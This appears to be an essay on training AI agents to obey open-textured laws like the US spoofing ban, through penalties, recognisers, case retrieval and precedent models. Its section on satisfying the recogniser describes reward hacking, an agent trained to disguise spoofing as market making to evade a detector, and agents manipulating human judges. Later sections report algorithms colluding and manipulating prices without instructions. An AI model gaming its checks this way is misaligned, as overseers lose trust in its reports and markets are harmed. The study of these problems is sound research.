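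The other traders' losses are a reason to doubt that the guided agents avoided spoofing. High-frequency traders lost about $1,700 a day when trading alongside an honest trader and about $85,000 alongside the guided agents, which is more than half of what the spoofing strategy cost them. Some of the losses may come from ordinary competition, since the law does not protect traders from a rival with a better strategy. But the guided agents may also have found a form of spoofing that the recogniser misses. Somebody would have to read a sample of their orders to find out.

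### A ceiling on violations

With a fixed penalty, the developer has to guess how large it must be. Constrained reinforcement learning starts instead from the number of violations the developer will tolerate. If *R* is the agent's total reward, *C* the number of violations and *d* the ceiling, the problem is to find the policy π (the agent's way of choosing actions) that solves

maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *d*

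where E means the expected value. The usual way to solve it is with a Lagrangian, which turns the ceiling into a price:

*L*(π, λ) = E[*R*] − λ(E[*C*] − *d*), with λ ≥ 0

Here λ is the penalty for one violation. Training alternates between two steps. The agent improves its policy with λ fixed, and then the program raises λ if violations exceed the ceiling or lowers it if they fall below it.

Suppose honest trading earns $500 a day, while spoofing earns $50,000 and involves 20 violations. If a developer guesses a penalty of $1,000 per violation, the agent will learn to spoof, because spoofing still nets $30,000. Honest trading pays better only when the penalty exceeds $2,475 per violation. With the constrained method, the developer doesn't have to guess, because training raises the penalty, λ, until the violations fall.

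However, the ceiling applies only on average. With *d* at 0.1 violations a day, the agent can stay within the ceiling by spoofing all day once every 200 days, and it earns more than if it never spoofed. No court would accept this as compliance. A ceiling of zero removes the allowance, but false alarms also count as violations, so the agent must then avoid any lawful conduct that triggers one. A recogniser normally counts the violations, and if it catches only half of them, a measured rate of 0.1 a day means a true rate of 0.2.

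In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose a way to make AI systems respect rights such as those to life and property. They would train a recogniser to predict what an official adjudicator would decide about a plan. The system would block plans whose risk of violating these rights is above a threshold, and penalise other plans in proportion to their risk. The threshold can't be zero, because nearly every action carries some risk and the system would hardly ever act. They point out that people already accept about 1.3 deaths a year for every 10,000 road vehicles.

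They also suggest setting the penalty at *R*max / *p*, where *R*max is the most the system could earn from its main task. The formula makes sense only if *p* is the highest acceptable probability of a violation, although they describe it as the probability with which the system should respect the right. If *p* is 1%, the penalty is 100 times the maximum reward, and no plan with more than a 1% chance of a violation is worth carrying out. Under their description, the same standard would make *p* 99%, so the penalty would barely exceed the maximum reward and the system could accept a plan with a 98% chance of a violation. The formula also requires the reward to have a maximum. Trading profit has no natural maximum, so the developer would have to impose a cap.

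### Training on cases

The recogniser in these methods could learn from court decisions instead of a script. Nay proposes this and calls it "reinforcement learning with legal feedback". Nay argues that courts' views would give the reward a firmer basis because the people who rate outputs in ordinary training often fail to foresee consequences and have preferences that do not carry over to new situations. Nay did not train an agent this way. Labels like those in the M&T example would penalise an agent for conduct that somebody had only been accused of. Court opinions also mostly judge what the defendant did, not the alternatives, but an agent with five ways to invest a client's savings needs a score for each.

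One way to fill the gaps is to invent cases. *GoldCoin* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this for the privacy rule under HIPAA, the US law on health information. GPT-4 wrote a short story to illustrate each of 269 provisions that permit a disclosure and 40 that forbid one. In one story, a nurse reports her hospital's poor sterilisation to the state health department, which the rule permits. In another, a clinic sells a patient's records to a drug company, which the rule forbids. Each story includes the sender, the recipient, the person concerned and the type of information. These elements come from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a disclosure is proper if it fits the norms of its setting, such as a doctor's surgery or a workplace.

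Fan and colleagues trained four small open models on these stories and tested them on real court cases. The models became very good at telling whether HIPAA applied, with the best one right 99.5% of the time. They were less accurate at telling whether HIPAA permitted the disclosure, with a top score of 79.4% over 107 cases. The published results imply that 87 of those disclosures were permitted and 20 forbidden, so a program that always answered "permitted" would have scored 81%. The model that scored 79.4% also mostly answered "permitted", and caught only 5 of the 20 forbidden disclosures.

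Before training, another of the four models, Mistral-7B, caught 18 of the 20 forbidden disclosures but also condemned 51 of the 87 permitted ones. After training, it caught 13 of the forbidden disclosures and condemned 19 of the permitted ones. The stories had made it much less over-compliant but somewhat more under-compliant, a trade-off that a single accuracy figure would hide. The stories evidently taught the models something that the text of the rule did not, because when Fan and colleagues trained the models on the text alone, accuracy on the same question rose by less than three points for two models and fell for the other two, in one case by 13 points.

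This method suits HIPAA better than it would suit a ban on manipulation, because HIPAA's provisions are detailed enough to write stories from, while much of what counts as manipulation is found only in decided cases. Invented stories can also give away their answers, as judges' accounts can. For example, the clinic sends the records "without Jane's knowledge or consent", and the patient later files a complaint.

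Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Reasoner*, used a reward. They had 6,348 cases under HIPAA, the EU's data protection regulation (the GDPR) and the EU's AI Act, each marked as permitted, prohibited or not applicable. They started with a small model that already had some training in scientific reasoning and taught it to imitate the written legal reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of 1 when the model's conclusion matched the recorded outcome and 0 when it did not. Average accuracy across the three laws rose as follows:

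| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 70.65% |
| After training in scientific reasoning | 79.71% |
| After imitating DeepSeek-R1 on legal cases | 87.36% |
| After reinforcement learning on outcomes | 88.29% |

The legal reward raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Judging by the percentages for each law, that is about four more correct answers among roughly 1,270 test cases, with three under the GDPR, one under HIPAA and none under the AI Act. Imitating a stronger model's reasoning raised accuracy far more. Some of the labels are also doubtful. Hu and colleagues describe all the cases as real, but courts can't have decided anything like the 3,000 that concern the AI Act, because its first prohibitions began to apply only in February 2025, three months before the paper appeared.

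Both studies tested whether a model could classify a case that somebody else had described. An agent could pass such a test and still commit the violation while carrying out a task. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) comes closer to training conduct. In its experiment, models carried out tasks for a user and had to decide what information to share along the way. Reinforcement learning on only about 700 synthetic examples substantially reduced improper disclosures without making the models worse at their tasks. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a human-annotated test of what AI assistants reveal through their actions. However, a program generated both the situations and the norms in the training examples, and no one has yet shown the same result with decided cases.

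### Reasoning from written principles

A developer can also write down what the cases have in common and train the model to reason from that. OpenAI's version of this is called deliberative alignment. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it, the developer sorts prompts by subject and gives each one, with the relevant policy, to a strong reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning and an answer. The developer then trains that model or another one to produce the reasoning and answer from the prompt alone, so it has to learn the policy well enough to apply it without seeing it.

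*STAR-1* (2025) applies the method to eight categories of harmful request, with policies based on those of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy has an objective and rules for responding. The researchers made 41,000 combinations of prompts and policies, but needed only about 1,000 examples for the final training set.

For spoofing, the policy could contain the statutory definition, the CFTC's explanation that good-faith cancellations are allowed, and the facts that counted against Coscia. The training prompts could include both the hedger who orders more than she needs and a trader who wants a decoy order. When refusing an order, a model trained this way could give a reason for a lawyer to check, whereas Byrd's recogniser gives only a number. But that reason may not be the real one. Kolt and colleagues warn that current methods for explaining a model's outputs often fail to capture what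 produced them.

Principles learned in training are also slow to change. If a higher court overrules a decision, the developer has to retrain the model, which Kolt and colleagues note can cost much more than editing its standing instructions. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) avoids retraining by supplying the principles while the model reasons. The model first works towards a useful answer, then applies the safety rules near the end of its reasoning, and finally checks the result against the full list. The paper also finds that models that reason before answering generally follow written specifications better than models that don't.

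How much a principle can settle depends on how specific it is. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and that OpenAI is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter. In Kaplow's terms, this is a move from rules towards standards, which leave more for whoever applies them to decide. A model could take all five values seriously and still not know whether DRW's bids were manipulation unless it also had the cases, or a policy written by somebody who had read them.

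### Learning to satisfy the recogniser

The main objection to all these methods is that the agent may learn to satisfy whatever scores it instead of obeying the law. Nay describes an experiment in which researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball, using ratings from people who watched through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. Nay also cites research in which more capable agents earned a higher measured reward but did worse at the real task. A recogniser that is good enough for one agent may therefore fail with a more capable one.

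Bajgar and Horenovsky discuss the "nearest unblocked strategy". When a constraint blocks an agent's best plan, the agent finds the closest plan that the constraint allows, even if that plan is wrong for the same reason. A spoofer could do this by placing enough genuine orders between its fake ones that no sequence of 20 actions resembled the training examples.

*Learning Not to Spoof* mentions a simulation in which Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman trained a spoofing agent to evade a detector. The agent learned to disguise its orders as market making, the lawful business of offering both to buy and to sell. Wang and Wellman deliberately rewarded evasion and Byrd did not, but reward shaping creates the same incentive because an agent keeps the full profit from any spoofing that scores zero.

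Byrd recommends using several recognisers. If three of them each miss 10% of violations, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one violation in 1,000. But recognisers trained on the same script would probably make the same mistakes, so the second and third would add very little. They need different training sources, such as scripts by different people, exchange logs from prosecuted cases and lawyers' labels on randomly chosen orders. False alarms also add up. If each recogniser wrongly flags 5% of lawful orders and any one of them can block an order, together they could block up to 15% of the agent's lawful orders.

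Another safeguard is a held-out judge, meaning a recogniser or a panel of lawyers whose verdicts play no part in training. If the training score keeps improving but the held-out judge's verdicts don't, the agent is probably exploiting the recogniser used in training. The closest equivalent in Byrd's experiment is the high-frequency traders' losses. Compared with the spoofing strategy, these improved much less than the score did. A held-out judge can lose its independence, because a developer who trains fifty versions of an agent and releases the one the lawyers like best has selected for pleasing those lawyers.

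New cases are harder to game because nobody could have trained on them. If a court ruled on a new scheme after training ended, a developer could use the ruling to test whether the agent avoids a violation that no one had labelled for it. Such rulings are rare and take years. In the meantime, the developer could pay people to invent spoofing strategies unlike the original script, find the ones that the recogniser misses, and add them to the training data. This would have to continue while the agent keeps learning, since each new version may find a gap that the last one did not.

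Bajgar and Horenovsky add a safeguard for the human judges, whom a capable agent might learn to manipulate. The agent describes a plan and predicts its consequences, and a random draw decides whether the agent may carry it out. If the plan goes ahead, the developer can check the prediction against what happens. If it doesn't, the judges rule on the description, and the plan cannot have influenced them because it was never carried out. The agent would have to give up some good plans, and the judges would see only what it chose to describe.

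## Can an agent reason from precedents at the moment it acts?

An agent can look up decided cases when it faces a choice and compare them with what it is about to do, so it does not have to learn all the case law in training. The developer then needs an account of when earlier decisions determine the answer and when they leave it open. Philosophers have not agreed on one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, there is no consensus on why arguments from precedent have rational force, or even on whether they have any. Researchers in AI and law have made more progress on the narrower question of which new decisions would contradict a given set of past ones.

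### Factors for each side

HYPO, a program from the 1980s, generated arguments about trade secret disputes, in which one company accuses another of misusing confidential information. It described each case along 13 dimensions, or aspects that could affect the outcome. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) explains that ten of these were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the owner had revealed the secret during negotiations. Others were matters of degree, such as how many outsiders the owner had told. Telling a few might make no difference, while telling many would help the defendant.

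Its successor, CATO, instead used factors, which are facts that are either present or absent and always favour the same side. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) counts thirteen for each side. For example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant obtained the information by deception, and weaker if the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders.

A CATO argument has up to three moves. The plaintiff cites a precedent that shares factors with the new case and in which the plaintiff won. The defendant can answer with a counterexample, which is a case at least as similar that the defendant won, or can distinguish the precedent by pointing to a factor that makes the new case weaker for the plaintiff. The plaintiff can then reply that another factor makes up for this weakness. CATO's factors form a hierarchy, so if the earlier defendant used deception and the new one used invasive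 surveillance, the plaintiff can argue that both are improper ways of getting the information.

These moves show what each side could say, but not whether the judge is free to choose between them.

### The reason model

The philosopher John Horty proposed a test for whether precedents settle a new case. In his reason model, as *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes it, a precedent consists of the factors in the case, the outcome, and a reason, which is the set of factors favoring the winning side that the judge considered sufficient for the outcome. The decision ranks that reason above all the opposing factors together. Later judges may decide either way, provided that their own rankings do not contradict earlier ones. A new case is settled if only one outcome meets this condition and unsettled if both do.

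Suppose two courts have ruled on traders who cancelled large bids, treating the following facts as evidence of whether the trader ever wanted the bids to trade. Avery had programmed her software to withdraw her bids as soon as anyone traded against part of them (*w*), and she had a small offer waiting on the opposite side of the market (*o*). In her favour, the bids had stayed open for several seconds (*e*). The court held her liable and gave *w* as its reason. Brandt also had a small offer on the opposite side (*o*), but he was covering a hedge (*h*), and he cancelled just after news had moved the market (*n*). The court ruled for him because of the news. The two rankings are

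{*w*} > {*e*} and {*n*} > {*o*}

A ranking still holds if the stronger side gains factors, so the Avery ruling also puts {*w*, *o*} above {*e*}. The table applies both rulings to three new traders.

| Case | Towards unlawful | Towards lawful | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avery (precedent) | *w*, *o* | *e* | Unlawful, because of *w* |
| Brandt (precedent) | *o* | *h*, *n* | Lawful, because of *n* |
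| Copper trader | *w* | *e* | Must be unlawful |
| Wheat trader | *o* | *e*, *h*, *n* | Must be lawful |
| Gas trader | *w* | *n* | Unsettled |

A court could rule for the copper trader only by ranking *e* above *w*, but the Avery court ranked *w* above *e*. It could rule against the wheat trader only by ranking *o* above *e*, *h* and *n* combined, but the Brandt court ranked *n* alone above *o*. Either ruling on the gas trader would be consistent with the precedents, because no court has compared *w* with *n*.

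These five facts form 21 combinations with at least one fact on each side. The two rulings settle six and leave 15 open. If a court now holds the gas trader liable because of *w*, that ruling adds {*w*} > {*n*} and settles two more. A case with *w* on one side and both *e* and *n* on the other would still be open, because two facts that are each too weak to outweigh *w* might outweigh it together.

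A precedent can settle more new cases if the judge's reason is recorded along with the outcome. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes an alternative, the result model, which ignores the reason. In that model, a precedent controls a new case only if every difference between them makes the new case at least as strong for the side that won. The copper trader's case would then be unsettled, because she had no small offer on the opposite side and so looks slightly less guilty than Avery. A developer who recorded only the outcomes of the two precedents could therefore settle three of the 21 combinations instead of six. Some sources don't give a reason the developer could record, such as a jury's verdict or an FTC complaint that lists several failings "taken together".

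Lawyers would more naturally say that later courts narrow a rule. A court could add "unless news has just moved the market" to the rule "Bids that withdraw when touched are unlawful". It could not add "unless the bids stayed open for several seconds", because Avery's bids did and she still lost. Horty has shown that courts that may only add conditions to an earlier rule, and must leave earlier results standing, can reach exactly the decisions that his ranking allows.

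But judges sometimes revise an earlier court's reason. A later court might say that Avery lost because of the automatic withdrawal and the small offer together. The copper trader's case would then be open again. A program that stores {*w*} as the reason treats a question that lawyers could still argue about as settled.

Somebody must also decide which factors are present, such as whether *e* applies if bids stayed open for 0.9 seconds. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* describes factors that apply at a threshold and others that depend on a trade-off, such as whether a stolen secret saved the defendant enough time or enough money. Choosing the threshold raises the same uncertainty that Hart found in borderline uses of the word "vehicle". Still, if a log records "treated 0.9 seconds as *e*", a lawyer can dispute that specific decision.

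Real collections of cases also contain contradictions. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which one plaintiff wins and another loses despite having more factors in favour and fewer against. A third case can then fall under both decisions, which require opposite results. The paper's model therefore includes when and where courts decided each case, because a judge may have to follow only one of the conflicting decisions.

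### Asking a language model to compare cases

Language models can compare written descriptions without a list of factors. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025; first released in 2023) tested this on two tasks in which groups disagree about what is acceptable. One was deciding whether to keep or remove comments on three Reddit forums. The other was rating the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, as people with different experiences of online abuse would rate them.

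For each new comment, a program first retrieves the 15 past comments closest to it in meaning, measured by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, is then given these past comments one at a time, each with the moderators' decision, and labels each one relevant or not. The new comment gets the most common decision among the relevant ones, and the closest past comment breaks a tie. For comparison, the same model judged the comments using the forum's published guidelines and no past cases. Chen and Zhang also ran both versions with people in place of the model.

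An answer counted as correct if it matched what the moderators, or the average rater in that group, had decided. The table shows how many percentage points the past cases added to accuracy.

| Group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: raters who had seen abuse but not been its target | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Toxicity: raters who had been its target | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| Forum on the coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
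| Forum on video games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| Forum on personal conflicts | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

These are large gains from a simple method, although the samples were small. The human result for the coronavirus forum came from a single batch of ten comments. Chen and Zhang suggest that cases helped less on the personal-conflicts forum because its moderators are lenient even about doubtful comments.

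The participants also gave their own verdicts after reading the past cases, without having to follow them. In four of the five groups, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on the guidelines. The cases helped only when the program took the decision from the ones participants had selected. On the personal-conflicts forum it was the other way round, and free verdicts beat the guidelines by 20 points. Chen and Zhang did not try free verdicts with GPT-4 Turbo because the cases would not all fit in its input. Current models accept much longer inputs, so a developer could now run that comparison.

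A developer would have to change the method in several places to use it for law. It counts past decisions as equal votes, so three settlements would outweigh one appeals court ruling. It also treats every relevant case as a reason to decide the same way. The instructions to GPT-4 Turbo defined a past decision as relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities" to the old one. Coscia's conviction is relevant to the hedger who orders more than she needs mainly because of how the two cases differ, but this procedure would count it as a vote against her.

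The method also never flags a case as unsettled. If the model finds no relevant precedent, the program uses the decision from the closest past case. That is reasonable for a forum with thousands of comments to process, but a trading agent should tell its supervisor when it finds no relevant precedent.

Checking precedents also takes time. Fifteen retrieved cases require fifteen queries to the model, while Coscia's software completed its whole cycle in about two-thirds of a second. A trading firm could use precedents to approve a strategy before the market opens, and again whenever the agent proposes a change, but it could hardly do so before each order. A negotiating agent that exchanges emails over several days has time to check every message.

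### Building a collection of cases

Chen and Zhang could use decisions that moderators had already made. No such record existed for how an AI system should respond to people who want legal advice, so Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out to build a collection of cases in *Case Repositories*.

The researchers began with 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum on legal problems. In one, the owner of a mobile game company asks what its legal strategy should be. The company has millions of users, sells their data and shows them advertisements. In August 2023 the researchers held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly practising lawyers. The experts considered responses ranging from a refusal to a detailed answer that cites particular laws, and discussed which facts would change their view. For the game company, these included where it operates, what kind of data it collects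 and whether any users are children.

GPT-4 then varied the questions one fact at a time. It wrote three versions of the game company question, in which the advertisers collect no data, collect data separately, or share it with the company. In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each response would be, and correct details that make no sense.

The workshops are the most useful part for an open-textured prohibition because they produce something close to CATO's factors. Commodities lawyers could say which facts would change their opinion of a cancelled order, and a language model could then write versions of the case with and without each fact. The public's ratings would not replace a court's decision, though. Most people may think it underhanded to profit from a contract that others have misunderstood, but a judge found it lawful when DRW did so.

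Feng and colleagues also warn that cases on which people have no firm view may make poor precedents. If a developer removed such cases from a legal collection, the agent would lose its examples of unsettled questions, as happened when Nay left the "unsure" steps out of the scoring. The developer would do better to keep these cases and mark them as unsettled.

### Cases or principles

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares this approach with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles. If a developer tells a model to be fair, the model has to infer what "fair" means from how people used the word in its training data, and the developer cannot easily predict the result. A set of decided cases shows what fairness required in particular situations, and the developer has at least read those cases.

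Caputo also draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that people can often agree on the right outcome without agreeing on why, which he called an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, people might all accept that an online service should treat children differently from adults, some because children are easily misled and others because parents should decide. A collection of cases can record the outcome without requiring people to agree on the reasons first.

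The main objection to reasoning from precedents is that any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others, and the cases don't show which similarities matter. A model could learn from the Avery and Brandt rulings that women lose and men win. Caputo thinks developers using the current approach cannot fully predict how a model will extend its precedents to a new case. They could add examples until only the right similarity fits, but that would come close to listing every possible situation in advance, which cases were meant to avoid.

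Sunstein replies that broad principles leave even more room for arbitrary choices. His example is Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1927 Supreme Court opinion that allowed a state to sterilise a woman against her will. Holmes cited an analogy, but Sunstein thinks the decision came from a very general principle about public welfare, which Holmes never tested against the closer cases. Sunstein later conceded that a judge also needs some theory of which analogies are better.

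Caputo therefore proposes combining principles with cases. People would choose the principles, a language model would write cases that test them, and people would decide those cases and explain their answers. Some principles would rank above others to help when they conflict. Caputo would also stop having experts pick the relevant facts at the start, because that excludes everyone else's idea of what matters.

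That last criticism is stronger for a chatbot's manners than for a legal prohibition. A legislature has already passed the law, and courts have authority to decide which facts matter under it, as the Seventh Circuit did when it relied on the conditions under which Coscia's software cancelled orders. The objection about similarity applies to both, but judgments help with it because they usually include the judge's reasons, which a bare list of outcomes lacks. According to Caputo, no one has yet used the case-based approach to train or align a language model, so the comparison with principles still rests largely on argument.

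### Whether the answer depends on the wording

An agent's verdict on a planned trade should depend on the trade, not on how somebody described it. Language models have had trouble with this. In 2025 Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme put 500 questions from real lawsuits to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. Each model sometimes named a different winner when asked exactly the same question again, even with the randomness setting at zero. In the same year Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues asked models whether a legal text covered a given situation, and found that changing the question's format could produce a very different conclusion.

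Newer models have replaced the ones that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested, so their results do not show how unstable current systems are. A more recent study, *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026), used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to score texts against thirteen legal instruments that apply in Canada and Quebec. The scores stayed stable across repeated queries. However, the study used only fifteen test texts, and repeating a query is an easier test of stability than rewording it.

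Developers can measure the effect of rewording by describing the copper trader's plan in ten ways, some in her words and some in a prosecutor's, with the same facts in each. Since the invented precedents settle her case, any answer of "lawful" is an error. The gas trader's plan, reworded the same way, should get "unsettled" all ten times. If the model instead answers "lawful" five times and "unlawful" five times, the average would look suitably uncertain, but the agent would act on whichever answer it happened to get.

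Kolt and colleagues suggest that canons of construction, the conventions lawyers use to resolve doubtful wording in statutes, could reduce ambiguity in the principles that developers write for AI systems. They cite 2025 work by Luxi He and colleagues, who tried both rewriting unclear principles and telling the model how to interpret them. Each method made a panel of interpreters more consistent. However, the agent also needs to interpret the principles correctly, and a convention can lead every reader to the same wrong meaning.

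Another remedy is to have the model answer only narrow questions of fact, such as whether the software cancels when somebody trades against the order. An ordinary program could then compare the factors with the precedents, and it would always return the same result for the same factors. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) gives some reason not to leave this comparison to the model. It evaluated language models on legal reasoning with CATO's hierarchy of factors and found that longer reasoning was not always better. The model would still make mistakes about the facts, but a reviewer could find them without following a long legal argument.

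### New and overruled precedents

Looking cases up has a clear advantage over training on them, because the model doesn't have to change when the law does. Once somebody adds a new ruling to the collection, the agent can find it the next time it searches. Feng and colleagues point out that a collection kept outside the model can also be used with a different model.

Handling an overruled precedent takes more care. Suppose an appeals court decides that the Avery ruling was wrong because the trial judge had misread the statute, and sends the case back for a new trial. The ranking {*w*} > {*e*} disappears, which leaves the copper trader's case unsettled. It becomes lawful only if the court also holds that keeping bids open for several seconds outweighs the automatic withdrawal. A developer who changed every label that relied on Avery from "unlawful" to "lawful" would give the agent a permission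 that no court had granted. The Avery entry should stay in the collection with the date it was overruled, so that a reviewer can tell which law applied when the agent acted.

The model may also have learned outdated law in training. Caputo gives the example of the US test for punishing dangerous speech, which changed from "clear and present danger" to "imminent lawless action" in 1969. A language model's training data includes plenty about both. If a court overruled a well-known decision last week, the training data will still describe that decision as good law. The agent's instructions should therefore tell it to rely on the collection over what it learned in training, and a tester should check that it does, using a recent reversal such as Waller-Edwards.

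Stored summaries can go out of date in the same way. When the agent built by Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault starts up, it finds the three passages closest to the question "what are the key points of this document?", summarises them, and uses that summary to score every text. A new law added to its database would not affect the scores until the agent made a new summary, and perhaps not even then. The agent separated all the compliant test texts from the non-compliant ones, but the scoring step never searched for the provision that a text might breach, so this result is weak evidence that the agent would find an unfamiliar rule when it needed one.

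### When the search misses a case

Chen and Zhang measured how often a search can fail by calculating the best possible score from choosing perfectly among the retrieved cases. When the program retrieved only a few cases, even perfect choices sometimes gave the wrong answer because none of those cases had the right outcome. Accuracy stopped improving at about three to five cases for some groups, but was still improving at ten for the video game forum. A developer needs labelled test cases to find the right number for a new field.

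The effect of missing a case depends on how the agent uses the others. Under the reason model, as long as the precedents do not conflict, missing one can only remove a constraint. If the search misses Avery, the copper trader's case looks unsettled, but not settled in her favour. If the agent takes a majority vote of the precedents instead, one missing case can reverse the answer. Neither method is safe when the search finds an old decision but misses the one that overruled it, so the database should link the two and return them together.

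Searching by similarity of wording is likely to miss cases that share a legal point but little else. A wheat trader who plans to bid just before the close should find the DRW judgment, which concerned interest-rate swaps, but an embedding search may return every case about wheat instead. It would help to search for factors too, such as "bid above the market price" and "would have welcomed a trade". The system still has to allow for missed precedents. If a search finds the controlling precedent 95% of the time, an agent that checks 200 plans a day will judge about ten of them without it.

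### Different courts, different precedents

The law on a given plan may be settled in some places but not others. The Seventh Circuit's ruling on Coscia binds federal trial courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, but a federal judge in New York may disagree with it. The agent should therefore compare a plan only with decisions that bind the court likely to hear the case. Persuasive decisions from elsewhere can help predict the result but do not settle it.

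Case Law Grounding used the same language model for all five groups but gave each group its own past decisions, so switching audiences only required switching collections. A legal agent has a harder task because it first has to work out which collection applies. For example, a Californian company's agent, running on servers in Ireland, might persuade a customer in Warsaw to sign a contract. Kolt and colleagues list the location of the servers, the developer, the company using the agent and the people it affects as possible grounds for choosing the law, and ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make the choice. They suggest that an agent could use location data and any contract that names the governing law, then search an up-to-date database for that jurisdiction.

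The choice would matter to the customer in Warsaw, because a Californian court would look for signs of overpersuasion like those in Odorizzi, while a Polish court would apply the EU directive and ask how the pressure affected an average consumer. If the agent put both countries' decisions into one collection, it might use a ruling from one country to decide a case in the other.

When more than one law might apply, the agent can check the plan against each and go ahead only if all of them allow it. This is cautious, but it can rule out many lawful plans. If three jurisdictions each forbid a different 10% of the agent's plans, it will give up 30% of them, including many that were lawful where the customer lives. Kolt and colleagues call for tests of whether AI systems identify the right jurisdiction in practice. If a test states the jurisdiction in the question, an agent that reasons perfectly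 from cases will pass even if it would have chosen the wrong country's cases on its own.

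## What happens when a prohibition turns on intent?

Suppose two trading agents leave the same four entries in an exchange's log of wheat futures, with prices in dollars a bushel:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | Offers to sell 5 contracts at $6.01 |
| 10:00:00.2 | Bids for 200 contracts at $6.00 |
| 10:00:00.8 | Sells the 5 contracts at $6.01 |
| 10:00:00.9 | Cancels the bid for 200 |

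The first agent's developer wanted to sell five contracts at a good price. He wrote the large bid into the program as bait, with instructions to cancel it once the five had sold or as soon as anyone traded against it. The second agent belongs to a market-making firm. The firm wanted to hold more wheat, and it stood to gain from either order because its software estimated wheat's value at $6.005. Just before the last entry, the price of corn fell and the software lowered its estimate to $5.99, so buying at $6.00 no longer made sense. Under US law, the second bid is lawful, but the first is spoofing because the developer intended from the start to cancel it before execution.

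If somebody had sold 20 contracts to each agent at 10:00:00.5, the first would have withdrawn its bid for the other 180, and the second would have left it open. Nobody did, so the log doesn't show this difference, which decides the case. In Coscia's trial, prosecutors supplied the deciding fact with testimony from the designer of his software. A learner given only the log would see the same input labelled "unlawful" once and "lawful" once, and could only guess which label applied.

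A third agent could produce these entries without anyone having either reason. Byrd's simulated trader was not instructed to spoof. It chose one action at a time from its estimates of future profit, so neither the developer nor the program planned to cancel anything. Joe Hall, a partner at a US law firm, observes in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) that the law of manipulation has always assumed an actor who means to mislead the market.

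### Collusion and manipulation without instructions

Several experiments suggest that agents like the third one are a realistic concern. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which every speculator knows something about an asset's value. When one speculator trades heavily on that information, the price moves and the others make less profit. A cartel of speculators would trade less and earn more. The economists used Q-learning algorithms as the speculators and compared their profits with those of competitors and those of a perfect cartel.

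The algorithms earned more than competitors would "without agreement, communication, or intent". Goldstein (2026), one of the three economists, explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that this happened when the market had either little random trading or a great deal, but not in between. With little random trading, the algorithms learned that a large price move would set off aggressive trading by the others, so restraint was more profitable. With a great deal, aggressive orders often lost money through bad luck, and the algorithms stopped trying them. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both made the market less liquid and its prices less informative, although only the first resembles what a lawyer would call collusion.

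In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the same economists gave the algorithms some ability to plan ahead. When an asset's value rose, the algorithms bought together and pushed the price too high, which drew in investors who buy whatever is rising. Then the algorithms sold together. Regulators have assumed that human traders could hardly coordinate such a scheme without communicating, so they look for evidence of communication or intent, but there was none in this case.

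Goldstein argues that these results should carry over to real markets because an algorithm cannot distinguish a simulated market from a real one. This argument is incomplete because the simulated market is a simplification, and an algorithm's strategy depends on who else is trading.

Tran and Yu (2026) provide a partial check in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* They point out that high prices alone do not prove that a cartel exists, and that a cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who cheats. Their test copies a running market, forces one agent in the copy to cut its price or trade more aggressively for one period, and compares how the rival acts in the copy and in the original. Both versions use the same random draws, so nearly any difference comes from the forced move.

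In the test on Q-learning traders, rivals usually did not respond to cheating at all, and the traders held back because of the learning bias that Goldstein calls artificial stupidity. When there was little random trading, rivals did respond, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. The evidence is therefore stronger for artificial stupidity than for punishment, at least in trading.

Tran and Yu also trained small language models to set prices, rewarding them only for profit. They varied the opponent in training and then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table gives results from one training run of each kind. On the price scale, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

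| Opponent in training | Price the two copies reached | Share of a 10% price cut that the other copy matched | Did undercutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | None | No clear gain or loss |
| A firm that copied the agent's last price | 1.17 | None | Yes |
| A firm that repeatedly undercut it | 1.16 | All | No |

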